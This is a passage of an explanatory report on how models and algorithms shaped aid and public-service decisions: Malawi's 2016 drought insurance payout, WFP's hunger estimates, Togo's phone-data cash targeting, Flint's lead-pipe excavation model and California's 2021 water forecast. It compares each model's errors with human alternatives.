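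The definition of "normal" can have a similar effect. The model compared the season with the median of the previous five, most of which had been drier than Malawi's long-term average. Suppose those five seasons met 70%, 72%, 76%, 78% and 85% of the crop's needs, and the five before them met 84%, 86%, 88%, 90% and 92%. A new season at 77% is slightly better than the five-season median of 76%, but much worse than the ten-season median of 84.5%. A run of bad years can make another bad year look normal. In 2016 only two of Malawi's districts were classed as drier than normal, so the model counted affected people only in those two.

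### From the failed harvest to the payout

The rains started late, and long dry spells and unusual heat followed. At first the model showed a serious drought. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), carried out for Britain's aid department, gives the mid-season report's estimate of people affected as 2 million in one place and 4 million in another. Several weeks of heavy rain then brought the estimate down to about 20,000, all in two central districts, although field surveys found that the south was worst affected.

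In April 2016, members of the Malawian technical group that worked with the insurer refused to sign the end-of-season report because it didn't match the ruined crops they could see. The president declared a state of emergency the same month. In May, the national committee that assesses hunger, with support from UN agencies, reported that 6.5 million people would be unable to meet their food needs over the year to March 2017. The estimate later rose to 6.7 million.

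The insurer had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. Its staff and Malawian experts visited three districts in April and May. A researcher then studied five districts and, in August and September, surveyed farmers across the country. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days, but many had switched to varieties that ripen in about 90 days. Reeves puts the share of short-season maize at 60%. Correcting this assumption raised the model's estimate of the number of people affected by drought from 20,594 to about 2 million.

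On 14 November, African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of about $8.1 million under an amended policy. Malawi received it in January 2017, eight months later than planned.

Although people recognised the emergency when the model did not, the government and the insurer had together chosen the wrong type of maize for the model. The government was expecting El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, so it advised farmers to plant quick-ripening maize and gave free seed of this kind to about 1.8 million people. Nobody changed the model to match. In an interim analysis that Reeves cites, the insurer suggested that the mistake may have come from focusing on fitting the model to past droughts. Some members of the technical group told e-Pact that they would not yet have recommended using the model, while others remembered the group reaching a consensus.

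### Was it only the maize?

African Risk Capacity concluded that the model was robust and the data were at fault. VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*, a Reuters report, likewise says that long-season maize survived the drought but the short-season maize most farmers grew did not.

The farmer survey doesn't fully support this, because according to e-Pact it found low yields for both kinds of maize. The evaluators thought the maize assumption was a significant cause, but they could not confirm that it explained the whole error. Reeves adds that an earlier analysis by the insurer had also changed the maize type, and the estimate rose too little to trigger a payout.

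Heat probably contributed, because hot weather dries out soil and plants faster and the model didn't use the season's actual temperatures. In the survey, 53% of farmers said that heat had made the dry spells worse. Timing also mattered, because a three-week dry spell came when the short-season maize was flowering, when a lack of water does far more damage. The model accounts for a crop needing more water at some stages, but not for the extra harm a shortage does at the most sensitive stage. In the worked example, a 120-day crop with a score of 81% could still fail if the dry spell came while it was flowering.

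The model was also meant to estimate only the effect of one season's low rainfall, so it left out people still recovering from the previous year's floods and drought, as well as the effect of food prices. By May, maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for that time of year, so a family that bought its food could go hungry without losing any crops. Even the corrected estimate of 2 million was less than a third of the number of people in need.

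### Was the insurance worth buying?

ActionAid called the payout "too little, too late". Reeves argues that Malawi should have put the money into a contingency fund, social protection or hardier farming. He cites a cost-benefit analysis by Clarke and Hill, which African Risk Capacity had requested. The analysis advised against using insurance for losses expected at least once every five years, and Malawi's policy covered one-in-five-year droughts.

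The criticism of the payout's size would hold even if the model had counted all 6.5 million people. In that case, the policy would have paid its $30 million maximum, about 8% of the government's $395 million cost figure for the whole response.

Reeves also says the insurer should have had a reserve fund for cases where the model clearly misses a real crisis. A payout open to negotiation, though, loses some of the speed and certainty that are the main reasons for buying parametric insurance. Germany, one of the insurer's two main funders, opposed setting a precedent for such negotiations. But a strict rule against reviews would have left Malawi with no payout.

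African Risk Capacity rejected ActionAid's findings, according to VOA, and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model. It also told Reeves that the economic case for its insurance was well studied.

The experience of two other countries gives its argument some support. Mauritania paid about $1.4 million for a policy and received $6.3 million in January 2015, which helped to feed 50,000 households for four months. e-Pact's interviewees called it the country's fastest drought response ever. Kenya's experience shows that officials can also misjudge when they need insurance. The country stopped buying it after two years without a payout, then had a drought in 2016–17 that would have triggered one.

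### Who fed people in the meantime

The government had to appeal to donors for money, as usual. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, bought some maize, and charities gave what help they could. In July 2016 the response was still $304 million short of the $395 million it needed. People had identified the crisis correctly, but the aid system they ran was also slow to fund the response.

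Women farmers told ActionAid that, as a result, some of them had turned to sex work to buy food for their children and others had gone back to work on nearby estates. In the southern district of Nsanje, the drought had emptied the savings clubs that women relied on in emergencies, and many women were deep in debt.

Neither Reeves nor e-Pact attributes any deaths to the delay. The number of people it deprived of food is also unknown, but the government's plan gives a rough upper limit. The plan assumed that a $30 million payout would feed 1.1 million people, so $8.1 million in May would have fed about 300,000. The real number deprived is smaller if other aid reached some of them. According to e-Pact, officials said that knowing a payout was coming had helped them find other money for cash transfers, although nobody had yet verified this.

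Without the policy, Malawi would still have had its $4.7 million premium, enough to feed about 170,000 people on the same assumptions. That is a fairer human baseline than a perfect payout. When the insurance money arrived, the government proposed using $3.1 million of it to refill the national grain reserve, which would not feed anyone immediately.

Decisions made without any model may have done much more harm. Around 2000, under pressure from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, Malawi sold off grain reserves and cut farm subsidies. Reeves cites suggestions that these policies contributed to thousands of deaths after the droughts of 2001–02 and 2004–05.

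### Later payouts

Malawi didn't renew its policy for 2016–17, but it later returned to the scheme. *Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity Payment Process* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) examines a payout for the 2021–22 season. In August 2024 the government received $11.2 million after another El Niño drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million*. It had declared a state of disaster months earlier, so the money again came well after officials had recognised the problem.

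Slow payment is common across the scheme. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16 drought payouts made between 2020 and 2023 and found a median of 116 days from the end of the season to payment. Excluding countries where the model had disagreed with losses on the ground reduced the median to 68 days. This mismatch, known as basis risk, therefore still causes long delays even when a country is eventually paid.

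Much of the remaining delay came from people taking a long time to approve spending plans and from governments, which were often slow to release funds and buy food. Ward and colleagues studied five responses closely and found that only one was faster than conventional aid in a similar crisis. In three of the four responses for which they had evidence from communities, help came too late to stop families from cutting meals, borrowing or selling livestock and household goods. The evaluators called for a standard, faster way to handle disagreements with the model and an outside review of the model itself.

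### How often do automatic triggers fail?

Aid agencies increasingly use anticipatory action, in which a trigger releases money before a disaster. In El Salvador, for example, a plan by the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, covers up to 20,000 people in two drought-prone departments and takes effect when seasonal rainfall forecasts reach a set threshold. African Risk Capacity has also piloted insurance in Malawi and Zambia that pays out when drought is forecast. The insurance paid nothing in its first year, according to *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024).

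Agencies activated such plans 47 times in 2022 and 121 times in 2024, the Anticipation Hub reports. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* reports 146 activations that year, with almost $120 million for 9.6 million people.

Nobody seems to have published an overall rate of misses or false alarms for these schemes, and the number of activations isn't enough to calculate one. Suppose a trigger covers 50 seasons, ten of them with droughts, and activates in eight of the droughts and four normal seasons. Its record would list 12 activations, and a careful evaluator could discover that four were unnecessary. The two missed droughts, which are the exclusion errors that could kill people, wouldn't appear in the record.

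GPPi's *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (2026), an evaluation of German-funded projects, found that when aid arrived early, it helped to prevent irreversible harm, although the projects had not achieved all the possible savings. In *Future Fit*, Stephens, Young and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that early aid consistently improves food security, while the evidence on serious illness is weaker.

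Triggers may also miss more crises if nobody maintains them. Stephens and colleagues reviewed 40 plans for early aid and found only 18% assessed or allowed for future changes in hazards such as droughts and floods. The aid charity CARE (2026) says agencies need to update their data and forecasting systems regularly. Those updates have to include data on how people live and farm, since new climate data alone would not have shown which maize Malawi's farmers had planted.

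## AI that ranks who gets aid at the World Food Programme and in Togo

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) can't afford to feed everyone who needs its help. It estimates that 318 million people in 68 countries face acute hunger in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*. WFP's funding fell by about 40% in 2025. WFP uses AI mainly to find the places where hunger is worst. In 2020, the government of Togo used machine learning to choose which individuals would receive emergency cash.

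### What WFP leaves to software

WFP's best-known AI tool is HungerMap Live, a public website launched in January 2020 that estimates how many people in each region are short of food. A new version in April 2026 added forecasts of needs in 16 countries with the most severe hunger, with modelling support from Google, according to the World Food Programme's *WFP Releases HungerMap Live*. Staff still decide which communities to help first and whether to send food, cash or treatment for malnutrition.

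WFP also uses AI to plan delivery routes and to find people who have registered for aid twice, which it does by comparing photographs. Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, said that human teams take an immense amount of time to do this and still make mistakes (Mukherjee, 2026, *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*). Software is much faster, but a million people make about 500 billion pairs, so a program that wrongly matched only one pair in every billion would still produce 500 false matches. If nobody checked them, each could lead to somebody losing their food. Naidoo didn't say whether a person reviews every match before WFP removes a name.

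He did say that only about 3.5% of humanitarian staff have expert knowledge of AI, and that some staff try out tools without their organisation's safeguards.

### Estimating hunger where nobody has done a survey

WFP normally measures hunger by asking households how often they ate different kinds of food in the past seven days. It uses the answers to class each household's diet as poor, borderline or acceptable (*Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, 2023). Poor and borderline diets count as insufficient. But surveys are expensive, and war or bad roads can make them impossible.

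For regions without a recent survey, WFP's researchers built a machine-learning model that estimates the percentage of people with insufficient diets. It learned from past surveys in 78 countries. Its inputs include deaths in conflict, food prices, inflation, rainfall and vegetation, as well as the result of the region's last survey if there is one. The researchers trained 100 versions on different samples of the data and used the middle estimate. They then tested the method on later surveys that it had not learned from:

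| Information the model used | Variation between regions explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 81% | 7 percentage points |
| All inputs except the last survey | 74% | 9 points |
| National income and undernourishment only | 66% | 11 points |
| Last survey only | 51% | 15 points |

The full model is clearly better than relying on an old survey. However, two national figures that change once a year already explain 66% of the variation, so much of the model's accuracy comes from identifying which countries are usually poor and hungry. WFP already knows which countries those are and needs the model to detect when conditions in a region get worse.

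The researchers also compared the estimates with WFP's daily phone surveys in August and September 2021. About 44% of the estimates were within five points of the survey figure. In 7.7% of cases, the model put a region below 40%, WFP's line for very high hunger, when the true figure was well above it. It made the opposite mistake in 2.1% of cases. The model must have missed more than 7.7% of the very hungry regions, because not every region was above the line. If 30% of regions were, it missed about a quarter of those.

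Large errors were most common when the inputs were unlike the training data. A new war or currency collapse would likely cause this kind of distribution shift.

The researchers advised WFP to respond to a predicted deterioration with a quick survey, rather than send aid based on the estimate alone. This protects well against false alarms. It protects a region much less when its estimate is too low, because nothing prompts a survey there. Automatic drought triggers have the same weakness.

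These results are for the earlier model, and WFP's announcement of the 2026 version gives no accuracy figures for its new forecasts. The best independent evidence comes from similar forecasts by other researchers. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) used data from 80 countries to predict which areas would be in a food crisis three, six or nine months later, and its models did this reasonably well. Without data on past hunger classifications, though, the models could not reliably predict the more severe "emergency" level or which areas were about to enter a crisis, both of which are rare in the data.

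In places where hunger is constant, even the good results look better than they are. In Afghanistan, the forecasts scored 0.963 out of 1 under one official system for classifying hunger and 0.404 under another. On this measure, random guessing scores roughly the proportion of cases that are crises, which was 0.907 under the first system and 0.293 under the second. The forecasts therefore beat chance by about 0.06 under the first system and 0.11 under the second.

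### Finding Burhakaba

Somalia is WFP's main public example of the new HungerMap Live in use. allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) reports that WFP staff used its AI tools to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 km from Mogadishu. They then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's hunger analysis in Somalia, said the warning came before malnutrition could lead to displacement or death.

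Acting early plausibly saved lives, but this example can't show how many. Dangerously malnourished children were filling the district's medical centres, so staff might have found the problem without AI, perhaps some weeks later. One success also can't establish whether the tool missed another district that was just as hungry.

Renk also said that the new version helps to explain why conditions are getting worse. But a factor that predicts hunger well may not be causing it. Machefer and colleagues found that the level of local food prices was the most useful predictor worldwide but had no detectable effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. Outbreaks of fighting were weak predictors, but an unusually bad month of fighting raised that chance by roughly two to five percentage points. An agency that mistook the strongest predictor for the cause might send cash to offset high prices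 when families were hungry because fighting had closed the market.

About 6 million people in Somalia face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP can reach only one in ten people in need. Its office there is seeking another $192 million to fund its work until January 2027. Renk said that better evidence for choosing between communities doesn't make the shortage acceptable.

### Why funding cuts make ranking errors more dangerous

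If an agency can feed everybody, the order of its list doesn't matter. The less money the agency has, the more likely a person whom the software ranks too low is to fall below the cutoff. In an invented example, 1,000 people are hungry, and 200 of them will be in mortal danger without food. The ranking puts 60 of these 200 in the top 100 places, 110 in the top 200, 180 in the top 500 and 195 in the top 800.

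| People the agency can feed | In danger and unfed | The same with a perfect ranking | Difference due to ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 140 | 100 | 40 |

The ranking is equally accurate in every row, but its errors harm 18 times as many people when the agency can feed 200 as when it can feed 800. In the last row, most of the harm comes from the shortage, but better ranking could still save up to 40 people, since 40 of the 100 rations go to people who are not in danger.

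If other agencies are losing money too, a person whom WFP leaves out has less chance of getting help elsewhere. Cuts can also leave less money for surveys. WFP says its "data footprint" shrank by 25% in a year, so its models have fewer recent surveys to work from at a time when more depends on them.

WFP hopes that AI will make up for some of the lost funding. Naidoo has suggested that AI can improve the agency's operational efficiency and predictive accuracy by as much as 30% to 50%. This is WFP's own claim, and The Straits Times reports it without a baseline or method. Even if every dollar went 50% further, which is very unlikely, WFP could do only 90% as much as before after a 40% cut (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). With a 30% gain, it could do 78% as much.

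WFP is also scaling back its plans. It wanted $13 billion to help 110 million people in 2026. For 2027, the World Food Programme (2026) plans to help 91 million for just over $12 billion.

WFP's money for food aid in Afghanistan has halved. Its deputy executive director, Carl Skau, said that people would die during the winter and that the agency had cut off widows with many children. He was describing deaths from shortage. No ranking could have fed all of those families, although a bad one could have caused more deaths.

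### How Togo used phone records

Togo launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when pandemic restrictions stopped many people from working. People registered by phone and received about $20 a month through mobile money. The first phase paid roughly 510,000 people in and around the capital, chosen by the jobs they had declared when registering to vote. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes and its last census was from 2011.

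Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the substitute they helped the government to build:

1. A model estimated the wealth of every 2.4 km square in the country from satellite images. The government used the results to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
2. Interviewers telephoned 8,915 mobile phone users in September 2020 and asked about their households and possessions.
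3. The researchers linked the answers to each person's phone records, with their consent. A machine-learning model then learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty. It had up to about a thousand measures for each person, such as how many contacts they had and how often they called at night.
4. The model estimated how much every phone user in the country consumed each day. Among people who registered from the 100 cantons, the programme paid those with the lowest estimates until the money ran out. There was enough for 29% of them.

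Where people made their calls was especially informative. Location alone gave a correlation of 0.35 with the survey measure of poverty, compared with 0.41 for all the inputs combined. So the model was still largely a geographic rule, but a much finer one than paying everyone in a particular canton.

### How many of the poorest people it missed

The researchers used survey data to work out how many of the poorest 29% each method would have left out. They did this for the rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

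| Method | Poorest people missed, rural | Poorest people missed, national |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
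| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Ten-question poverty score | not available | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 37% |

The proxy means test in the last row estimates a household's consumption from a few facts, such as what it owns. Togo would have needed a recent register of every household to use either of the last two methods. The 37% is also a best case, because these tests become less accurate over time.

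Machine learning based on phone data did better than every other method Togo could have used in the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. With money for 60,000 recipients, it would have sent about 28,200 payments to the poorest group, 4,800 more than if the government had chosen whole prefectures. In the national simulation, it did only two percentage points better than choosing whole cantons, and slightly worse than paying farm workers.

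The rural figures depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. The phone interviews were too short to record everything a household consumed, so the researchers treated the results of a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty. That test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, and a version designed for rural areas explained only 17% there. The researchers trained the phone model to predict the test's results and then judged it by the same test, so it could be worse at finding the people who consumed least than the table suggests.

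### People the score never considered

Most of the people who missed out on rural Novissi were lost before the algorithm ranked anyone. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The algorithm then selected 47% of the poorest registrants. If these steps were independent, about 14% of the poorest people would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47), compared with 11% under prefecture targeting and 29% with a perfect ranking. The steps actually overlap, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that helping more people register would have done as much good as a much better model.

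Lack of a phone was one of the obstacles. In rural areas, 33% of women had one, compared with 71% of men. Some people without a phone could register by using their own SIM card in someone else's, but borrowing a phone takes time and a willing lender. The people most likely to be missing from the phone data were also poorer than the rest. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed about $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

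The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and they found only small differences between ethnic groups. But they tested only households with matching phone records, so they could not detect unfairness towards households without such records.

### How quickly the models go out of date

Aiken and colleagues tested what happened when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old. The share of payments going to the poorest group fell by 10% to 14%. In the rural programme, a relative fall of that size would lower the share from 47% to between 40% and 42%, hardly better than the 39% from targeting by prefecture. A government that reused such a model in a later emergency might gain almost nothing from it.

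Newer studies suggest that phone records may be less useful for identifying sudden hunger than lasting poverty. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) compared results from four countries and found that models predicted long-term measures such as wealth more accurately than temporary hardship. Each country had only one round of surveys, so the researchers could not test whether phone data would show a family's situation getting worse.

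Household surveys have a similar problem. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used national surveys from six countries to study when proxy means tests need updating. Researchers at the World Bank found that these tests can miss a sharp rise in poverty entirely, because housing, education and possessions barely change when a family suddenly loses its income. More sophisticated machine learning doesn't help if the inputs stay the same, so the solution is to collect information that changes quickly, such as what people are eating.

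### Was there a better human alternative?

The argument for AI ranking is strongest when the alternative is crude and there is little time. In Togo, visiting every rural household would have been slow and might have spread COVID-19. The government's realistic alternatives were rules based on place or occupation, and the phone model made fewer exclusion errors than any of them. The government could also have divided a $4 million budget equally among the 154,238 people who registered, but that would have given them $26 each, while paying 29% of them gave about $89 each. The researchers calculated that if an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, every targeting method could do better than equal payments, provided the government chose the right number of recipients.

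The comparison left out selection by neighbours or village leaders, which is common in other countries. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites research from Burkina Faso in which both community rankings and proxy means tests became less accurate over time, but communities were better at predicting who would be poor later. They seem to have given weight to facts about families that the formula undervalued. However, local leaders can favour their friends, and village meetings would have been hard to hold during a pandemic. Still, Togo's results show that the phone model was better than simple rules, not that it was better than people who know the families.

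*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records identified the poorest households in Afghanistan nearly as accurately as surveys of consumption or wealth. Combining phone records with surveys was more accurate than using either alone.

In Togo, the researchers published the model's 53% error rate, which partly answers critics who worry that AI ranking hides its mistakes. Governments seldom measure how many poor people a geographic rule leaves out. But a person can't use an overall error rate to find out whether the model was wrong about her. In India, Bismillah Bee could at least trace the car that the software had wrongly linked to her husband. A woman in Togo whose score was slightly too high would have no single false fact to correct, because the score combined hundreds of details of her phone use.

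An appeal would therefore need separate evidence of poverty, such as a home visit, which would be affordable if only some people appealed. If the government paid 29% of the 154,238 registrants, it would refuse about 109,500. If one in ten of those appealed and each official made ten visits a day, 50 officials would finish in about 22 working days. At the model's measured error rate, roughly 22% of the people refused would belong to the poorest group. If the people who appealed were typical of those refused, about 2,400 would succeed, and the government could pay them by reserving around 5% of the budget. It would need to reserve more if the poorest people were more likely to appeal.

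Kapila (2026) argues in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* that AI can make aid more efficient but cannot be coded to make moral choices. In Togo, the government had already made the main moral choices when it decided to put the poorest first, work in 100 cantons and pay through mobile phones. Those decisions excluded many people whom no model scored.

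## Water decisions by model in Flint and California

Many decisions about water now start from a model's prediction, although people usually have the final say. Flint, Michigan, used machine learning to find lead pipes, stopped for a year and then resumed. California relied on a non-machine-learning statistical formula that badly overestimated the state's water supply in 2021.

### What AI does in water systems

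Water utilities have been slow to adopt AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey of 49 large American utilities, found that only 12 had used it in any form, and those uses were experiments, partial models or tools that staff ran by hand. The more recent *State of the Water Industry Report* from AWWA, the American utilities' association, described the association's members as "cautiously exploring" the technology. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, found almost no use of AI in decisions about maintaining and replacing equipment.

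Most of the AI that utilities use is advisory. Water Online's *AI Agents In Your Water Utility* (2026), an article from a software company, describes systems that help staff find leaks, choose pump settings and forecast demand. Chemical dosing is riskier, because a wrong dose can make water unsafe. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* reports that a wastewater utility in Virginia has piloted generative AI to optimise dosing and power use. A mistake there wouldn't go straight into drinking water.

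Some AI acts without a person. According to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for narrow jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued this guidance with several other governments in December 2025. It covers industry in general, so it doesn't show how many waterworks have such controllers.

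The surveys measure adoption, not harm, and can't show whether an AI decision in a water system has ever killed anyone.

### How the Flint model chose where to dig

In April 2014 Flint began taking its drinking water from the local river to save money. Officials failed to treat the water properly, and it corroded the lead service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the mains. Residents drank contaminated water for nearly two years. The state and federal governments later provided over $125 million to replace the lines, but nobody knew which homes had lead pipes.

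*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki et al., 2018) describes Flint's records as more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. Workers later checked 1,489 homes that these records listed as having copper pipes, and at about a quarter of them found another material in at least part of the line.

The researchers trained a model to estimate each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe (lead or galvanised steel). The model was a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The most useful inputs were the home's age, value and location, and the model also used water tests and the city's unreliable records. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by neighbourhood. In neighbourhoods where crews had dug at only a few homes, it kept the estimates close to the city average.

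The city could find out what a pipe was made of by fully excavating it, which cost thousands of dollars, or by digging a small inspection hole with a truck-mounted water jet and vacuum hose. The small hole cost as little as $250, but this method failed 20% to 25% of the time because the jet couldn't get through paving. The researchers recommended replacing pipes at the homes with the highest probabilities, but inspecting homes where the result would improve the model most. These often had a probability near 70%, since inspecting a home at 99% would reveal little.

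Each inspection result went back into the model. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives every home on a street a 70% chance of having a lead pipe, and this estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier inspections, seven of which found lead. If crews inspect five homes and find copper in all of them, the estimate for the rest of the street falls to 7 ÷ 15, or 47%. If they find lead in all five, it rises to 12 ÷ 15, or 80%.

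The model correctly classified 91.6% of 1,606 test homes that were not in its training data. Abernethy and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but these rates fit their other results only if the two labels are swapped. The model therefore seems to have missed about 3% of hazardous pipes and flagged 27% of safe ones as hazardous. In a city with 20,000 hazardous pipes, roughly the researchers' lowest estimate for Flint, a 3% miss rate would leave 600 homes with a hazardous pipe classified as safe.

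### The year without the model

In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model. The share of excavations that found a hazardous pipe, known as the hit rate, collapsed:

| Period | How the city chose homes | Excavations | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, early 2016 | Water tests and residents' vulnerability | 36 | 92% |
| First results, autumn 2016 | Similar criteria | 171 | 96% |
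| 2017 | Officials, with the model's help | 8,833 | about 70% |
| 2018 | AECOM, without the model | 10,531 | 15% |
| 2019 | With the model again | not given | about 70% |

The first two rows come from Abernethy and colleagues. The 2017 and 2019 figures come from the researchers, as reported in MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*, and the 2018 figures come from WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*.

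The crews still had lead pipes to find. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares where AECOM dug with the model's predictions, which the firm had received. In the five voting precincts where it dug most, AECOM excavated at 1,565 homes. The model had predicted a hit rate of about 19% there, and the actual rate was about 8%. In the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, between 84% and 93%, AECOM dug at only 74 homes, and nearly all of them had hazardous pipes.

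Contractors earned $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. With a hit rate of $r$, each replacement therefore cost

$$5000 + 3000\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

dollars. At 70% this comes to about $6,300, and at 15% it is $22,000.

It is unclear why the city dropped the model. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* says the reasons "remain unknown". *AI Versus Lead Poisoning* partly attributes the decision to residents' complaints that crews replaced their neighbours' pipes and left theirs in the ground. The mayor, Karen Weaver, also wanted crews to check every service line. According to Michigan Public (2019), she announced this after workers had exposed only a short section of some pipes and wrongly recorded those pipes as entirely copper.

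Checking every home was a reasonable aim, because a family with a low probability could still be one of the 600. But a city that plans to dig everywhere still has to choose where to start. Suppose that 20,000 homes need checking, half have hazardous pipes and crews can dig at 10,000 a year. With a 70% hit rate in the first year, crews replace 7,000 pipes in that year and 3,000 in the next. With a 15% hit rate, they replace 1,500 and then 8,500. The total cost is the same, but 5,500 more families wait until the second year.

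The city agreed to go back to the model in 2019, after a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

### How good was the human baseline?

Flint gives an unusually direct comparison because the city tried both methods of choosing homes, and excavation showed which was more accurate. The recovery in 2019 makes it harder to attribute the poor results in 2018 to anything except the choice of homes. Webb and colleagues built the model, and members of the team later founded BlueConduit, which sells the technology, but their figures for 2018 come from public excavation records.

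But AECOM was a weak human baseline. In 2016, officials reached 92% and 96% by choosing homes with high lead readings, pregnant women or young children. Their task was easier because those homes were concentrated in three neighbourhoods where lead was very common. Officials also kept much of the control in 2016 and 2017. Abernethy and colleagues say that their work had less influence on which homes got new pipes than on which got inspections. The 70% in 2017 is therefore the combined result of people and the model, and it is far better than AECOM's result alone.

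The hit rate also counts every pipe equally, whether it serves a baby or a healthy adult, although lead is especially harmful to children's development. Officials accounted for this in their early criteria. Webb and colleagues do not estimate any effect on health or deaths. Lead is also linked to heart and kidney disease in adults, so some of the harm from a year's delay could appear much later, with nothing to connect it to the order in which crews dug.

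### Why California's forecast failed

California's water supply depends on mountain snow that builds up in winter and melts in spring. From February to May each year, the state's Department of Water Resources forecasts how much water will run off into rivers and reservoirs between April and July. Water managers use the forecasts to decide how much water to release and how much to promise to farms and cities.

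The California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023) describes how staff forecast runoff. They entered the latest measurements of rain, snow and river flow into a statistical equation, and mostly used historical medians for the months still to come. The equation predicted runoff from past correlations among these quantities. It did not include soil moisture or temperature.

In a simplified example, the snow in a normal year holds 100 units of water, of which 20 soak into the ground and 80 reach the rivers. A formula fitted to such years will predict runoff of 80% of the water in the snow. In a dry year with 60 units, it predicts 48. If the parched ground absorbs 30 units instead of the expected 12, only 30 reach the rivers, and the forecast is 60% too high.

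Something similar happened in 2021. The previous year had also been dry, and the first snow fell on very dry soil, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Hydroclimate Report Water Year 2021*. A record warm and dry spring followed. On 1 April the snowpack was 60% of average, but the main rivers carried about as much water as in 2014 and 2015, when the snowpack was 25% and 5% of average. The department's April forecasts were 68% too high for the Sacramento River region, 45% for the San Joaquin and 46% for Tulare Lake, according to its *Water Year 2021* (2021).

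The auditor's combined figures for the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys show how slowly the forecasts fell. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or to supply about three households for a year.

| Forecast in 2021 | Predicted runoff, million acre-feet | Amount above the actual 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% |
| March | 6.0 | 71% |
| April | 5.7 | 63% |
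| May | 4.0 | 14% |

The department also published a range that was supposed to contain the true figure 80% of the time. In April even the bottom of the range was 385,000 acre-feet too high.

The California Nevada River Forecast Center, a federal office whose model included soil moisture, saw the problem sooner. In March 2021 the state's staff emailed to ask why the centre's forecasts were so much lower than theirs, and the centre replied that the difference was probably the dry soil. The state's staff tried to adjust their own model but struggled, probably because its design had no direct way to include soil data. In April the California Nevada River Forecast Center (2021) warned publicly that few storms and "extremely dry soils" had left a bleak outlook.

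People outside the calculation knew the missing fact, as they did when Malawi's drought model used the wrong type of maize. But better inputs only partly solved the problem. The federal centre also overestimated the 2021 supply, though it corrected its estimate faster. A local irrigation district whose model also used data relevant to climate change overestimated the supply too, and its forecasts over five years were not consistently more accurate than the state's.

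The department had said in 2008 that it would need new forecasting tools because of climate change. It hired the US Geological Survey in 2010 to develop some, but dropped that work in 2019 because the models were taking too long and were impractical to run.

### What the error did to water releases

The forecasts affect releases through fixed rules. California classifies each year on a scale from wet to critical, based partly on the median forecast. In a wetter category, the big state and federal water projects may have to release more from their reservoirs to protect wildlife and keep salt out of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. The 2021 error could have put the year in the wrong category, but conditions were so dry that the first forecast already put it in the lowest one, which the auditor called fortunate.

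One local agency, El Dorado Irrigation District, did lose water because the April forecast was too high. The licence for its dams sets the minimum flow of its streams according to the state's forecasts, so the district had to let through about 925 acre-feet that it could otherwise have stored, enough for 2,750 households for a year. That is a tiny fraction of the forecast's error of 2.2 million acre-feet.

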